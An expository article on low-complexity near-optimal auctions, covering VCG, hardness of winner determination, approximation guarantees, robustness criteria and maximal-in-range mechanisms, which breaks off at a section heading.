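# Low-complexity near-optimal auctions: giving up a little performance to save a lot of computation

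## Optimal auctions and what stops them from being run

An auction is a procedure for deciding who gets what, and at what price, when the seller does not know what the goods are worth to the buyers. Each bidder has a *valuation*, known only to that bidder, which assigns a monetary value to every possible bundle of items. A bidder's profit is its value for what it wins minus what it pays. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns bids into an allocation and payments. Most mechanism designers try to maximize either welfare or revenue. *Welfare* is the total value that the winners place on what they receive. Payments cancel out because they only move money from bidders to the seller. *Revenue* is the sum of the payments.

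Economists have known the welfare-maximizing auction since the early 1970s and the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item since 1981. With more than a few items, though, the welfare-maximizing auction is usually impossible to run. Low-complexity near-optimal auctions are substitutes that people and computers can carry out, and researchers study how far they fall short of the optimum. The subject belongs to game theory and theoretical computer science, and has been called algorithmic mechanism design since a 1999 paper by Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen.

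### The second-price auction

The simplest case has one item. In the auction that William Vickrey described in 1961, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 10, and let $h$ be the highest bid among the others. The winner pays $h$, whatever their own bid. If $h$ is below 10, a bid of 10 wins, and any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and earns nothing. If $h$ is above 10, a bid of 10 loses and earns nothing, but winning would mean paying more than the item is worth to the bidder. So a bid of 10 is at least as good as any other, and the bidder does not need to guess what the others will do. If all bidders bid their values, the item goes to whoever values it most.

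Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, treat this match between theory and practice as an exception. They hold that optimal mechanisms are generally too complex to use, and the difficulty begins as soon as there is a second item for sale.

### Several items: the VCG mechanism

A seller with several different items could run a separate second-price auction for each. That works badly when items are *complements*, worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham give the example of a pair of shoes in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. If each shoe is sold separately, one bidder may win the left shoe and another the right, or bidders may offer next to nothing for the left shoe for fear of not getting the right one. A *combinatorial auction* avoids these problems by letting people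 bid on bundles.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to this setting. Let $b_i(S)$ be the value that bidder $i$ reports for bundle $S$. The auctioneer picks the allocation of non-overlapping bundles with the highest total reported value,

$$(S_1^*,\dots,S_n^*) \in \arg\max_{(S_1,\dots,S_n)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i(S_i),$$

and charges each bidder $j$

$$p_j = \max_{(S_1,\dots,S_n)} \sum_{i\neq j} b_i(S_i) \;-\; \sum_{i\neq j} b_i(S_i^*).$$

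The first term is the highest total value the other bidders could get without $j$, and the second is the total value they get with $j$ present. The difference is the loss that $j$ causes the others. With one item, the winner pays the second-highest bid and losers pay nothing.

The proof that honesty pays is hardly longer than before. Write $v_j$ for bidder $j$'s true valuation. Its profit is

$$v_j(S_j^*) + \sum_{i\neq j} b_i(S_i^*) \;-\; (\text{a term that } j \text{ cannot influence}).$$

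The auctioneer maximises $b_j(S_j)$ plus the reported values of everyone else. If $j$ reports $b_j = v_j$, the auctioneer is maximising what $j$ cares about, so a false report cannot lead to an allocation that is better for $j$. This argument requires the auctioneer to find the true maximum.

An example adapted from Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham has two items, *a* and *b*. Red bids 10 for *a*, Blue bids 8 for *b*, and Green bids 15 for the pair and nothing for either alone. Red and Blue together offer 18, so they win. Without Red, the best allocation gives Green both items, for a value of 15. With Red, the other bidders get a value of only 8, from Blue, so Red pays 15 − 8 = 7. By the same calculation, Blue pays 15 − 10 = 5. The seller collects 12, although Green was willing to pay 15 for the same two items, because the mechanism maximises welfare, not revenue. If Green bids 19 instead,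 Green wins both items and pays 18.

### Communication

Two problems keep sellers from using VCG on a larger scale. The first is the length of the bids. With $m$ items there are $2^m$ bundles, and each bidder must report a value for every one. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen put this at roughly a thousand numbers for 10 items and a million for 20, and a modern spectrum auction may have hundreds of items.

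When valuations are unrestricted, an auctioneer cannot find the best allocation by asking for only a few numbers. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any exchange of messages that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. Even with two bidders, this means a price for each of the $2^m - 1$ non-empty bundles. The bound counts only messages, so it holds even if the bidders and the auctioneer have unlimited computing power.

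The situation is different when valuations have more structure. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) arranged valuations without complements in a hierarchy of classes, each strictly containing the next. Each example in the table except the last belongs to the class in its row but violates the condition in the row below.

| Class | Condition | Example |
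|---|---|---|
| General | Extra items never lower the value of a bundle | A fine dinner is worth 10, a fine wine 10, the two together 40 |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values | Any one of three items is worth 2, any two 3, all three 5 |
| XOS | There are several price lists, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any one list | Any one of three items is worth 2, any two 2, all three 3 |
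| Submodular | An item adds no more to a bundle than it adds to any part of that bundle | Three items are worth 2, 2 and 4, but no bundle is worth more than 4 |
| Gross substitutes | Raising the price of one item never lowers the demand for another | A red shirt is worth 10, a blue shirt 10, the two together 10 |

In the subadditive example, two items can be complements for someone who already holds the third. That person gains 1 from a second item but 3 from the other two together. In the XOS example, three of the lists put a price of 2 on a single item and zero on the rest, and a fourth puts 1 on each item. The second item adds nothing and the third adds 1, so the valuation is not submodular.

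The difference between submodular and gross substitutes valuations is harder to see. Suppose the three items in the submodular example cost 0, 1 and 2. The bidder buys the first two, for a profit of 3. If the price of the first item rises to 2, the bidder does best to buy only the third. The bidder therefore drops the second item even though its price has not changed, which gross substitutes does not allow.

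That last distinction turns out to matter a great deal. With gross-substitutes valuations a modest amount of communication is enough to find the best allocation, and with submodular ones the requirement is exponential again. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan also showed that the easy class is thin. For three or more items, gross-substitutes valuations fill no volume at all in the space of possible valuations, whereas submodular ones do. (Volume says little about which valuations real bidders have.)

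### Computation

Short bids do not make VCG practical either. A *single-minded* bidder wants one particular bundle and places no value on anything less, so it can state its whole valuation as one bundle and one number. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham relay a report that bidders in a VCG auction of timber-harvesting rights in New Zealand were nearly single-minded, each typically wanting every location in one area.

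The auctioneer must now choose the winners. Several bidders can win together only if no two of them want the same item, and the auctioneer wants the set with the highest total value that meets this condition. With $n$ bidders there are $2^n$ sets. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen consider checking them all hopeless from about 50 bidders. That threshold is slightly low for a fast machine, which could check a billion sets a second and finish in two weeks, but with 100 bidders the same machine would need about 40 trillion years. VCG also requires a further optimisation for each winner to compute the payments.

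Computer scientists consider an algorithm practical if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The distinction matters as computers get faster. With $n$ bidders, doubling a computer's speed lets an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps handle about 40% more bidders in the same time, but lets a search through all $2^n$ sets handle only one more.

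Choosing among single-minded bidders is *NP-hard*, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm, though many other problems with exponentially many candidate solutions do. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

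To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for some problem already known to be hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham give a way to turn such a search into an auction. The auction has one item for each pair of users who are *not* friends. Each user is a single-minded bidder who offers 1 for the set of all items whose pair includes that user. Two users can then both win exactly when they are friends, so the winners in the best allocation form the largest group of mutual friends. A method that always found the best allocation quickly would therefore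 also find this group quickly.

The problem is hard only when there are many bidders and many items. If the number of bidders is no more than the logarithm of the number of items, or vice versa, it can be solved exactly and quickly.

Unlike the bound on communication, this kind of hardness depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Almost all specialists believe the conjecture, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that it was still open, even after proofs the week before of a simpler algebraic relative. Even if P ≠ NP is true, it rules out only algorithms that are always fast and always right. Fortnow points out that software could still handle the cases people care about. Whether an auction's cases are of that sort has to be tested in practice.

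### Information

A third obstacle affects sellers who want revenue. A seller can run VCG without knowing how bidders' values are distributed, because truthful bids lead to the highest welfare whatever the values are. No auction maximises revenue whatever the values are. With a single buyer, the best price is the most that buyer will pay, which the seller does not know. The usual approach is to assume that the seller knows the probability distribution of the buyer's value and to maximise average revenue. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a price $p$ sells with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The best price depends on the distribution. When several bidders have different distributions, the revenue-optimal auction, which Roger Myerson found in 1981, depends on the details of every distribution.

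Sellers rarely have such details, and past sales can be an unreliable guide to them. Roughgarden (2014), in an earlier survey also titled *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, considers a buyer whose value is some large number $M$ with probability $1/M$ and otherwise zero. A price of $M$ earns 1 on average. But if $M$ is a million, a seller with records of a thousand past buyers has almost certainly seen only zeros and cannot tell whether $M$ is a million or a billion. Without some assumption about the shape of the distribution, no finite number of past sales guarantees the seller a useful share of the optimal revenue.

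### What "truthful" can mean

Once the model includes distributions, an auction can be truthful in several senses. The strictest is *dominant-strategy truthful* (DSIC, for "dominant-strategy incentive compatible"), which means that acting on one's true valuation is best whatever the other bidders do. The second-price auction and VCG are both DSIC when all bids are sealed and simultaneous.

Honest bidding may not be a dominant strategy in a second-price auction when bidders take turns. In *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) describe an auction in which each bidder hears the earlier bids before making its own. Suppose the first bidder has a value of 10, and the others have decided, for whatever reason, to bid 9 if the first bid is exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. The first bidder then wins at a price of 9 by honestly bidding 10, but at a price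 of 0 by bidding 11.

The other bidders in that story behave perversely, since their actions have nothing to do with what the item is worth to them. The weaker notion ignores such behaviour. It calls a mechanism *truthful*, without further qualification, if following one's true valuation is a best reply whenever the other bidders follow theirs, whatever those valuations are. (The technical name is ex-post equilibrium.) The auction in turns is truthful in this sense. The two notions coincide in sealed-bid auctions, and Dobzinski and colleagues complain that papers on the subject do not always distinguish between them.

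*Bayesian truthful* (BIC) is a still weaker condition. It requires only that honesty be best on average, when the other bidders are honest and their values come from a known distribution. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported. Against an honest rival, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and earns $r(v - r/2)$ on average, which is highest at $r = v$. Honesty is therefore best for a bidder who knows only the distribution, but a bidder with a value of 0.8 who learned that the rival had reported 0.2 would do much better to report 0.21.

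Requiring a truthful auction to be dominant-strategy truthful makes little difference when there are two bidders with unrestricted valuations. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) shows how to convert any truthful auction of this kind into a dominant-strategy one with roughly three times the communication. With three bidders, Dobzinski and colleagues found a case in which the increase in communication is exponential. They also found an exponential increase for gross-substitutes valuations, even with two bidders. In that setting, a truthful mechanism can reach the highest welfare with communication polynomial in the number of items, but every dominant-strategy mechanism that does so needs an exponential amount.

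## What "near-optimal" and "low complexity" mean

Suppose a seller wants a single item to go to whoever values it most, but has no time to run an auction. The seller could hold a lottery among the $n$ bidders. This achieves at least $1/n$ of the highest possible welfare on average, and exactly $1/n$ if only one bidder has any use for the item. The seller could instead announce a *posted price*, a take-it-or-leave-it price set in advance, and sell to the first bidder willing to pay it. Hartline (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Approximation*, shows that a well-chosen price achieves at least 63% of the highest welfare on average, however many bidders there are, if their values are independent draws from one known distribution.

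Both results are *approximation guarantees*. A mechanism $M$ guarantees a share $\alpha$ of a benchmark $B$ over a class of settings if

$$M(s) \ge \alpha \, B(s) \quad \text{for every setting } s \text{ in the class.}$$

A setting can be a list of valuations or a probability distribution over them. If it is a distribution, $M(s)$ and $B(s)$ are averages. Many papers state the reciprocal, so "50%", "within a factor of 2" and "a 2-approximation" mean the same thing. The class of settings a guarantee covers matters as much as the percentage. The lottery's $1/n$ holds for any values, while the posted price's 63% requires values drawn independently from one distribution, and the right price depends on that distribution.

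### Measuring the loss

Some guarantees limit the loss to a fixed amount instead of a share. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen describe *t-level auctions*, which give each bidder $t$ minimum prices. A bidder's level is the number of these prices that its bid reaches. The item goes to the bidder with the highest level, with ties broken by bid. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a number of levels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ brings average revenue within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. A loss of 0.01 is 2% of an optimal revenue of 0.5 but all of an optimal revenue of 0.01. An advantage of shares is that they do not depend on the currency.

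Most guarantees cover the worst case, which may be very unusual. *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms* (Deng, Gao and Zhang, 2017) studies a way of assigning $n$ items to $n$ people without money, in which people take turns in random order and pick their favourite remaining item. In the worst case, the welfare of the best assignment is higher by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$. This requires everyone to rank the items the same way and have values close to 0 or 1. When values are drawn uniformly at random, the factor averages at most $1+e$, or about 3.7, even for large $n$. It also stays bounded after small random changes to the worst-case values.

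"On average" is ambiguous. Suppose the optimum is 100 on half of all days and 1 on the rest, and a mechanism achieves 100 and 0.1. Its average welfare is within 1% of the average optimum. But it falls short by a factor of 10 when the optimum is 1, so its average factor is 5.5. Deng and colleagues consider the average factor more suitable for a procedure run once in a while, and the comparison of average welfare more suitable for auctions run daily.

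In large-market results, the loss vanishes as the number of bidders grows, so these results may be of little use to a seller with five bidders. Other results compare a simple auction with an extra bidder to the optimal auction without one.

Guarantees also differ in whether the share stays constant or shrinks as the auction grows. Hartline (2010), in *Approximation in Mechanism Design*, counts a constant share as a success and a shrinking one as a sign of a bad mechanism or incompatible assumptions. That standard is too strict for auctions of many different items, where a share of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ items (10% for 100 items) can be close to the best that a truthful polynomial-time mechanism can guarantee.

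*Approximation schemes* can reach any chosen share $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, but they take longer as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Suppose $n$ bidders each need a known amount of a limited capacity, such as bandwidth. Choosing the most valuable set of bidders that fits is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A scheme can first round every bid down to a multiple of $\varepsilon B/n$, where $B$ is the highest bid. Rounding lowers the total value of any set of winners by at most $\varepsilon B$. The optimum is at least $B$ because the highest bidder fits alone, so the loss is at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. After rounding, the winners' total can take only about $n^2/\varepsilon$ different values. The algorithm goes through the bidders one by one and records the least capacity needed to reach each total, which takes about $n^3/\varepsilon$ steps.

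For 100 bidders and a loss of 1%, that is 100 million steps, which a fast machine can finish in well under a second. A scheme that took $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps would also run in polynomial time for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but here it would need $100^{100}$ steps. The best schemes therefore have running times polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ as well as in $n$. Such a scheme is not automatically truthful, because a winner who bids more may change the rounding and lose. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen credit Briest, Krysta and Vöcking with a version that avoids this problem without losing accuracy.

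### Measuring the saving

Complexity can also be measured in several ways, which can give different results for the same sale. Suppose a seller offers 20 items to one buyer, each at its own price.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Price parameters | Numbers the seller must choose | 20 |
| Questions asked | Queries the buyer must answer | 1 (which bundle do you want?) |
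| Bits exchanged | Length of the messages, once the buyer knows the prices | 20 |
| Menu length | Different combinations of bundle and price on offer | 1,048,576 |
| Running time | Steps of computation | 20 comparisons if the values of the items simply add up, and possibly a check of every bundle if they do not |

The sale is simple by the first three measures but enormous by the fourth. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, point out that the logarithm of the menu length is the number of bits the buyer must send, so a million entries need only 20 bits. They also proved that if the values add up and are independent, a menu whose length is polynomial in the number of items can earn 99% of what the separate prices earn. However, a seller needs a menu of exponential length to guarantee all but a share $1/n$ of the optimal revenue from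 $n$ items.

Running time is the more serious problem, and here the buyer has to do the computing. With a submodular valuation, finding the best bundle at given prices is NP-hard. Cai and Thomas (2019), in *Implementation in Advised Strategies*, note that the posted-price auctions with the best guarantees for submodular bidders require them to solve this problem. These auctions need little communication, but bidders may be unable to work out their best choice.

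For a seller who wants revenue, the number of past sales needed is another measure of complexity. Roughgarden's 2014 survey considers a single buyer with a *regular* distribution of values, which roughly means that very high values are not too common. Getting within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ past sales, or about a million for a 1% loss. For a narrower class that includes the uniform, normal and exponential distributions, it requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, or about a thousand.

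### Choosing the benchmark

The fraction of the optimum that a mechanism achieves depends on the benchmark. For the single buyer with a value uniform between 0 and 1, the best price of 1/2 earns 1/4 on average, while a seller who knew the buyer's value would earn 1/2 on average. The same price therefore achieves 100% of the first benchmark and 50% of the second. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, generally uses the best mechanism that respects the bidders' incentives as the benchmark, so that the ratio measures only the loss from not knowing the distribution. For welfare, the two benchmarks coincide because VCG achieves the full optimum.

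Often nobody can describe the optimal mechanism well enough to compare anything with it, so researchers use an upper bound on its performance instead. Hartline's proof for the posted price works this way. The price $p$ is set so that each of the $n$ bidders has a $1/n$ chance of being willing to pay it. The upper bound comes from dropping the limit of one item and requiring only that each bidder win with probability at most $1/n$. The best mechanism under this looser rule sells to every bidder whose value is at least $p$, and its average welfare equals the average value of such a bidder. The optimum with one item cannot be higher. The posted price sells the item with probability at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, and when it sells, the buyer's average value equals the upper bound. It therefore achieves at least 63% of the optimum.

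With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the upper bound is 0.75, the true optimum is 0.667 and a posted price of 1/2 achieves 0.5625. The posted price therefore achieves 84% of the optimum, but an analysis that compares it with the upper bound can establish only 75%.

In an extreme case, the measured loss can come entirely from the benchmark. Suppose a gambler may take a guaranteed prize of 1 or wait for a prize of 1,000 that comes with probability 1/1,000. Every strategy earns 1 on average. A prophet who knew the outcome in advance would earn almost 2 on average, so even the best strategy reaches only about half of this benchmark. Hartline's 2010 survey uses the prophet's earnings as a benchmark for auctions. Hartline concedes that the comparison is intuitively the wrong one, but it is much easier to work with than the gambler's best strategy, and he notes that a well-chosen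 upper bound often does not weaken the worst-case guarantee.

### The case for a guarantee, and its limits

The argument for choosing a mechanism by its guarantee has four premises:

1. The optimal mechanism is unavailable, so the seller must use a suboptimal one.
2. The seller does not know which setting will arise, only that it belongs to a certain class.
3. A mechanism with a guarantee of 63% achieves at least that share in every setting in the class, so no rival can beat it by more than a factor of about 1.6.
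4. A rival that cannot guarantee 63% falls below that share in at least one setting.

If all four premises hold, the mechanism with the higher guarantee is the safer choice, even though it could lose up to 37% of the value. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen defend this choice with the first premise, that full optimality is only "a utopia in the analyst's mind" and the real choice is between suboptimal mechanisms with a good guarantee and those without one. They add that the guarantee is a lower bound, so a mechanism that guarantees 50% may well achieve 90% on typical inputs.

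This answer depends on its premise, which fails with one item because the second-price auction is easy to run. A seller who posts a price to the two bidders above does give up 16% of the welfare, and needs some other reason to do so, such as speed.

Hartline imagines a client who is disappointed by a mechanism that guarantees only half of the optimal profit. The client can simulate it alongside a mechanism of their own and use whichever does better, which keeps the guarantee. This is a good reply for clients who have enough data to run the simulation, provided they choose before the bids arrive, because bidders might otherwise gain by influencing the choice. Hartline also argues that such mechanisms are common in practice because they are close enough to optimal, and that sellers would have dropped them if they were not. That is less convincing, since a seller rarely finds out what a different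 auction would have earned. Hartline adds that we learn more about good design from simple mechanisms with a factor of 2 than from schemes that reach 99% by brute-force search, though this matters more to researchers than to clients interested in profit.

None of these replies addresses a weakness in the last two premises, which leave out how likely each setting is. Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and their values are independent draws from the same regular distribution, which the seller does not know. The second-price auction guarantees 50% of the optimal revenue. *Scale-robust Auctions* (Hartline, Johnsen and Li, 2025) gives a random mixture of two auctions that guarantees 52.4%. With probability 0.806, the seller runs a second-price auction. Otherwise, the seller offers the item to the higher bidder at 2.447 times the lower bid.

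The mixture does better when very high values are fairly common. If a value exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)$, the second-price auction earns 50% of the optimum and the mixture about 53%. But if values are uniform between 0 and 1, the second-price auction earns 80% and the mixture only about 71%, so a seller who chose between them by their guarantees would pick the worse one here. For the narrower class of distributions that includes the uniform, normal and exponential, Hartline reports that no auction can beat the second-price auction's guarantee of 71.5%.

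A mechanism with almost no worst-case guarantee can still do well on average. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen cite simulations of a US spectrum auction in which a simple greedy rule averaged 95% of the optimum, though it guarantees no constant fraction of it. For scheduling tasks on machines without payments, researchers know which mechanism has the best worst-case ratio, but *Average-case Approximation Ratio of Scheduling without Payments* (2017) leaves open whether another is better on average.

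One remedy is to narrow the class of settings. Greedy auctions of a shared capacity guarantee 50% of the optimum in general, but 95% if no bidder needs more than 5% of the capacity. Assigning probabilities to the settings would also help, but it requires the seller to have detailed beliefs about distributions of distributions, the kind of knowledge that simple auctions are meant to do without.

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen call approximation possibly the most polarising topic between computer scientists and economists who design mechanisms. They think economists have largely ignored a useful tool, and that computer scientists have spent too much effort on small improvements in approximation factors. One such improvement came in the two-bidder problem, where a later auction by Jerry Anunrojwong raised the guarantee from 52.44% to 52.48%.

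### Max-min robustness

Many economists prefer a different standard for sellers who do not know the distribution. *Max-min robust design* looks for the mechanism with the highest worst-case revenue, without comparing it to any benchmark. A third standard, *min-max regret*, minimises the largest possible gap to the optimum. Hartline works out all three for a seller who knows only that a single buyer's value lies within a certain range. With a range of 1 to 100, the results are:

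| Goal of the pricing rule | Lowest average revenue | Lowest share of the optimum | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case revenue | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Highest worst-case share | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | 0 | 0% | 37 |

The max-min rule always charges 1, which is safe but gives up nearly all the possible revenue if the buyer's value is 100. The regret rule picks a random price between 37 and 100 and earns nothing from a buyer whose value is below 37. The highest-share rule charges 1 with probability 18% and otherwise picks a higher price at random, with low prices more likely than high ones. It earns on average 18% of the buyer's value, whatever that value is. Hartline therefore prefers shares when the same auction has to work for both cheap and expensive goods.

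Economists object that a mechanism's share of the optimum depends on where zero is set. If the optimal revenue is 100 and a mechanism earns 80, its share is 80%. After a fixed cost of 60, the profits are 40 and 20, so the share falls to 50%. Hartline answers that auctions have a natural zero, the outcome when nothing is sold. This works for revenue and welfare, but not for a seller who cares about profit after fixed costs.

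A single pricing rule may do well on all three standards. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, compared rules for a seller who knows the mean and the upper limit of a buyer's value. In some cases, the rule with the best worst-case share achieved only 68% of the best attainable worst-case revenue. A compromise rule always achieved at least 92% of the best attainable result on every standard. When the seller knew only the lower and upper limits, that guarantee fell to 58%.

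Max-min design has explained some familiar auction formats. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen cite a model by Gabriel Carroll in which the seller knows how each item's value is distributed but not how the values are related, and selling the items separately gives the highest worst-case revenue. But max-min design deals with missing information, and they see no obvious way to apply it when the obstacle is communication or computation. VCG, for example, is already max-min optimal because it achieves the highest welfare for every possible set of valuations, yet it is impossible to run with many items.

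## Why VCG fails with an approximate algorithm, and the repair by limiting the outcomes

VCG requires the best allocation, which is often impractical to find. If an auctioneer instead uses a fast approximation algorithm and computes payments from the VCG formula, the auction is no longer truthful, even when the algorithm comes very close to the optimum.

### Three bids that break the formula

In the earlier auction of items *a* and *b*, Red bids 10 for *a*, Blue bids 8 for *b*, and Green bids 19 for the pair. All three bids are honest, and exact VCG would sell both items to Green for 18. Suppose the auctioneer instead uses a greedy algorithm, as Lehmann and colleagues did when they showed that VCG payments fail with such algorithms. It considers the bids from highest to lowest amount per item and accepts each one whose items are all still free. Red offers 10 per item, Green 9.5 and Blue 8,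 so Red gets *a*, Green's bid fails because *a* is taken, and Blue gets *b*.

To compute the payments, the auctioneer reruns the algorithm without each bidder in turn.

| Bidder | What the others get without this bidder | What the others get with this bidder | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 19 (Green wins both items) | 8 (Blue wins *b*) | 11 |
| Blue | 10 (Red wins *a*) | 10 (Red wins *a*) | 0 |
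| Green | 18 (Red and Blue win) | 18 (Red and Blue win) | 0 |

Red pays 11 for something worth 10. Red would have done better by lying and bidding 9, because Green would then have come first and taken both items, and Red would have paid 19 − 19 = 0. Capping each payment at the bid would not help, because Red could then bid 9.6, stay ahead of Green and pay 9.6 instead of 10.

The greedy allocation is worth 18, about 95% of the optimum, but the proof that VCG is truthful requires the exact optimum. Red's profit is the total value of the allocation minus the 19 that the others would get without Red. This is 18 − 19 = −1 with the honest bid and 19 − 19 = 0 with a bid of 9. Red gains 1 because the lie improves the allocation by 1, which no lie could do if the auctioneer optimised exactly.

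A lie that would improve the allocation on its own can make it worse when other bidders lie too. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give the example of an algorithm that always awards a single item to the second-highest bidder, who then pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid below Alice, and Carol may end up with the item. No bidder has a dominant strategy, and the result depends on their guesses about each other.

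Approximation also makes the prices unreliable, because a VCG price is a small difference between two large totals. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) shows this for the auction in which the US government bought broadcast rights from television stations. The total value of 2,000 stations is 2,000 times the average, so a 1% error in one of the two totals shifts a price by 20 times the value of an average station. An algorithm that is 99% accurate, which is excellent by most standards, would therefore produce meaningless prices in this auction.

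### Nisan and Ronen's theorem

A better approximation algorithm would not solve the problem. Nisan and Ronen call an auction *reasonable* if every item that only one bidder wants goes to that bidder. They proved that if a truthful, reasonable combinatorial auction computes VCG payments from its algorithm's own allocations, the algorithm must find the exact optimum.

Most of the proof goes into showing that in a truthful auction of this kind, the algorithm always picks the best of all the allocations it ever produces. Suppose that it does not. For some valuations $v$ it picks an allocation worse than $y$, although it does produce $y$ for some other valuations $w$. No single bidder may be able to correct this, since several might have to change their reports together. Nisan and Ronen therefore change the reports one bidder at a time:

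1. Start from $w$, where the outcome is $y$. Replace each bidder's valuation in turn with its valuation from $v$, except that its share of $y$ is now worth an enormous sum. The outcome must remain $y$ throughout. If it changed, the bidder would gain by misreporting either before the replacement or after it.
2. Now remove the enormous sums, again one bidder at a time. At each step $y$ is the best allocation available, and the bidder could secure it by still claiming the enormous sum. In a truthful auction, the honest report must therefore lead to $y$ as well.
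3. At the end the valuations are $v$ and the outcome is $y$, which contradicts the assumption.

If the algorithm is not always optimal, there is some allocation that it never produces. Suppose each bidder wants only its share of that allocation. Then no two bidders want the same item, yet at least one bidder doesn't get an item that only that bidder wants.

Nisan and Ronen expect most natural methods, including greedy algorithms and local search, to meet the theorem's reasonableness condition, in which case VCG payments would not make them truthful. They left open whether the theorem holds for randomised algorithms. The theorem covers only VCG payments, so a greedy auction for single-minded bidders can still be truthful if each winner pays its *critical payment*, the lowest bid with which it would still have won.

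The result is worse when the auctioneer buys instead of sells. Suppose a company wants to send a film to many destinations over a network, and each link has a different owner with a privately known cost. If the auction is truthful, uses VCG payments and does not always find the cheapest set of links, then for some costs the set it chooses is arbitrarily more expensive than the cheapest. This is because, if the algorithm chooses badly for some costs and every link outside the cheapest set then becomes more expensive, truthfulness prevents it from switching to the cheapest set. As those costs rise, the cost of the set it chooses grows without limit.

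### Letting bidders correct the algorithm

Nisan and Ronen get around the theorem with the *second-chance mechanism*. Along with its valuation, each bidder submits an *appeal*, a short program that reads all the reported valuations and proposes different ones to feed to the algorithm. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the actual reports and on each appeal's proposal. The auctioneer then keeps the allocation that is best according to the actual reports and applies the VCG formula.

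In the three-bid example, Red would report 10 and attach an appeal that lowers its bid to 9. The algorithm finds an allocation worth 18 from the reports and one worth 19 from the appeal. Green wins both items, and Red pays nothing. Red gets the benefit of bidding 9 while still reporting its true value. If all bidders are honest, the outcome is never worse than what the algorithm would have found without appeals. Capping the time for appeals limits the total computation.

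Honesty is still not a dominant strategy here, but Nisan and Ronen show that it is *feasibly dominant*, meaning the bidder knows of no situation in which a different action would serve it better. They compare this to two people who submit programs to play chess for them. Neither can compute perfect play, but each can submit a program they know no reason to replace. In the auction, a bidder who knows of a useful lie can put it in the appeal, and the auctioneer will act on it only when it helps.

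The proof assumes that the bidder can compute its lies within the time limit and has studied only the algorithm, not the other bidders' appeals. A bidder who could predict those appeals might still gain by misreporting, and Nisan and Ronen do not know whether that would happen in practice. The property therefore depends on what the bidders know, which an auctioneer cannot check.

### Fixing the range in advance

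A *maximal-in-range mechanism* is still truthful in the ordinary sense. Before any bids arrive, the auctioneer fixes a set $R$ of allocations, called the *range*, that is simple enough to search completely. The auctioneer then finds the best allocation in $R$ according to the reported valuations and charges VCG payments computed over $R$ instead of all allocations.

The proof that VCG is truthful still holds when the outcomes are limited to $R$. If a bidder reports honestly, the auctioneer chooses the allocation in $R$ that maximises the bidder's true value plus the reported values of the others. A false report cannot lead to an allocation with a higher sum, and the rest of the bidder's profit does not depend on its report, so lying cannot increase its profit. An honest bidder also never makes a loss, because the best total with the bidder is at least as high as the best total without it.

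The greedy algorithm fails this test. Its range includes "Green wins both items", since it produces that allocation when Red bids 9, but it picks a worse allocation when the bids are honest. The range also must not depend on the bids, because otherwise a bidder could use a false report to bring a better allocation into consideration.

A simple range consists of the $n$ allocations that give everything to one bidder. VCG over this range is a second-price auction for the whole lot. In the example, Green wins and pays 10. If Green's value were 15 instead of 19, Green would still win, although Red and Blue together would get 18 from the items. The auction guarantees at least $1/n$ of the optimal welfare, because some bidder contributes at least that share of the optimum and values the whole lot at least as much as the part it receives there.

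### Identical units in blocks

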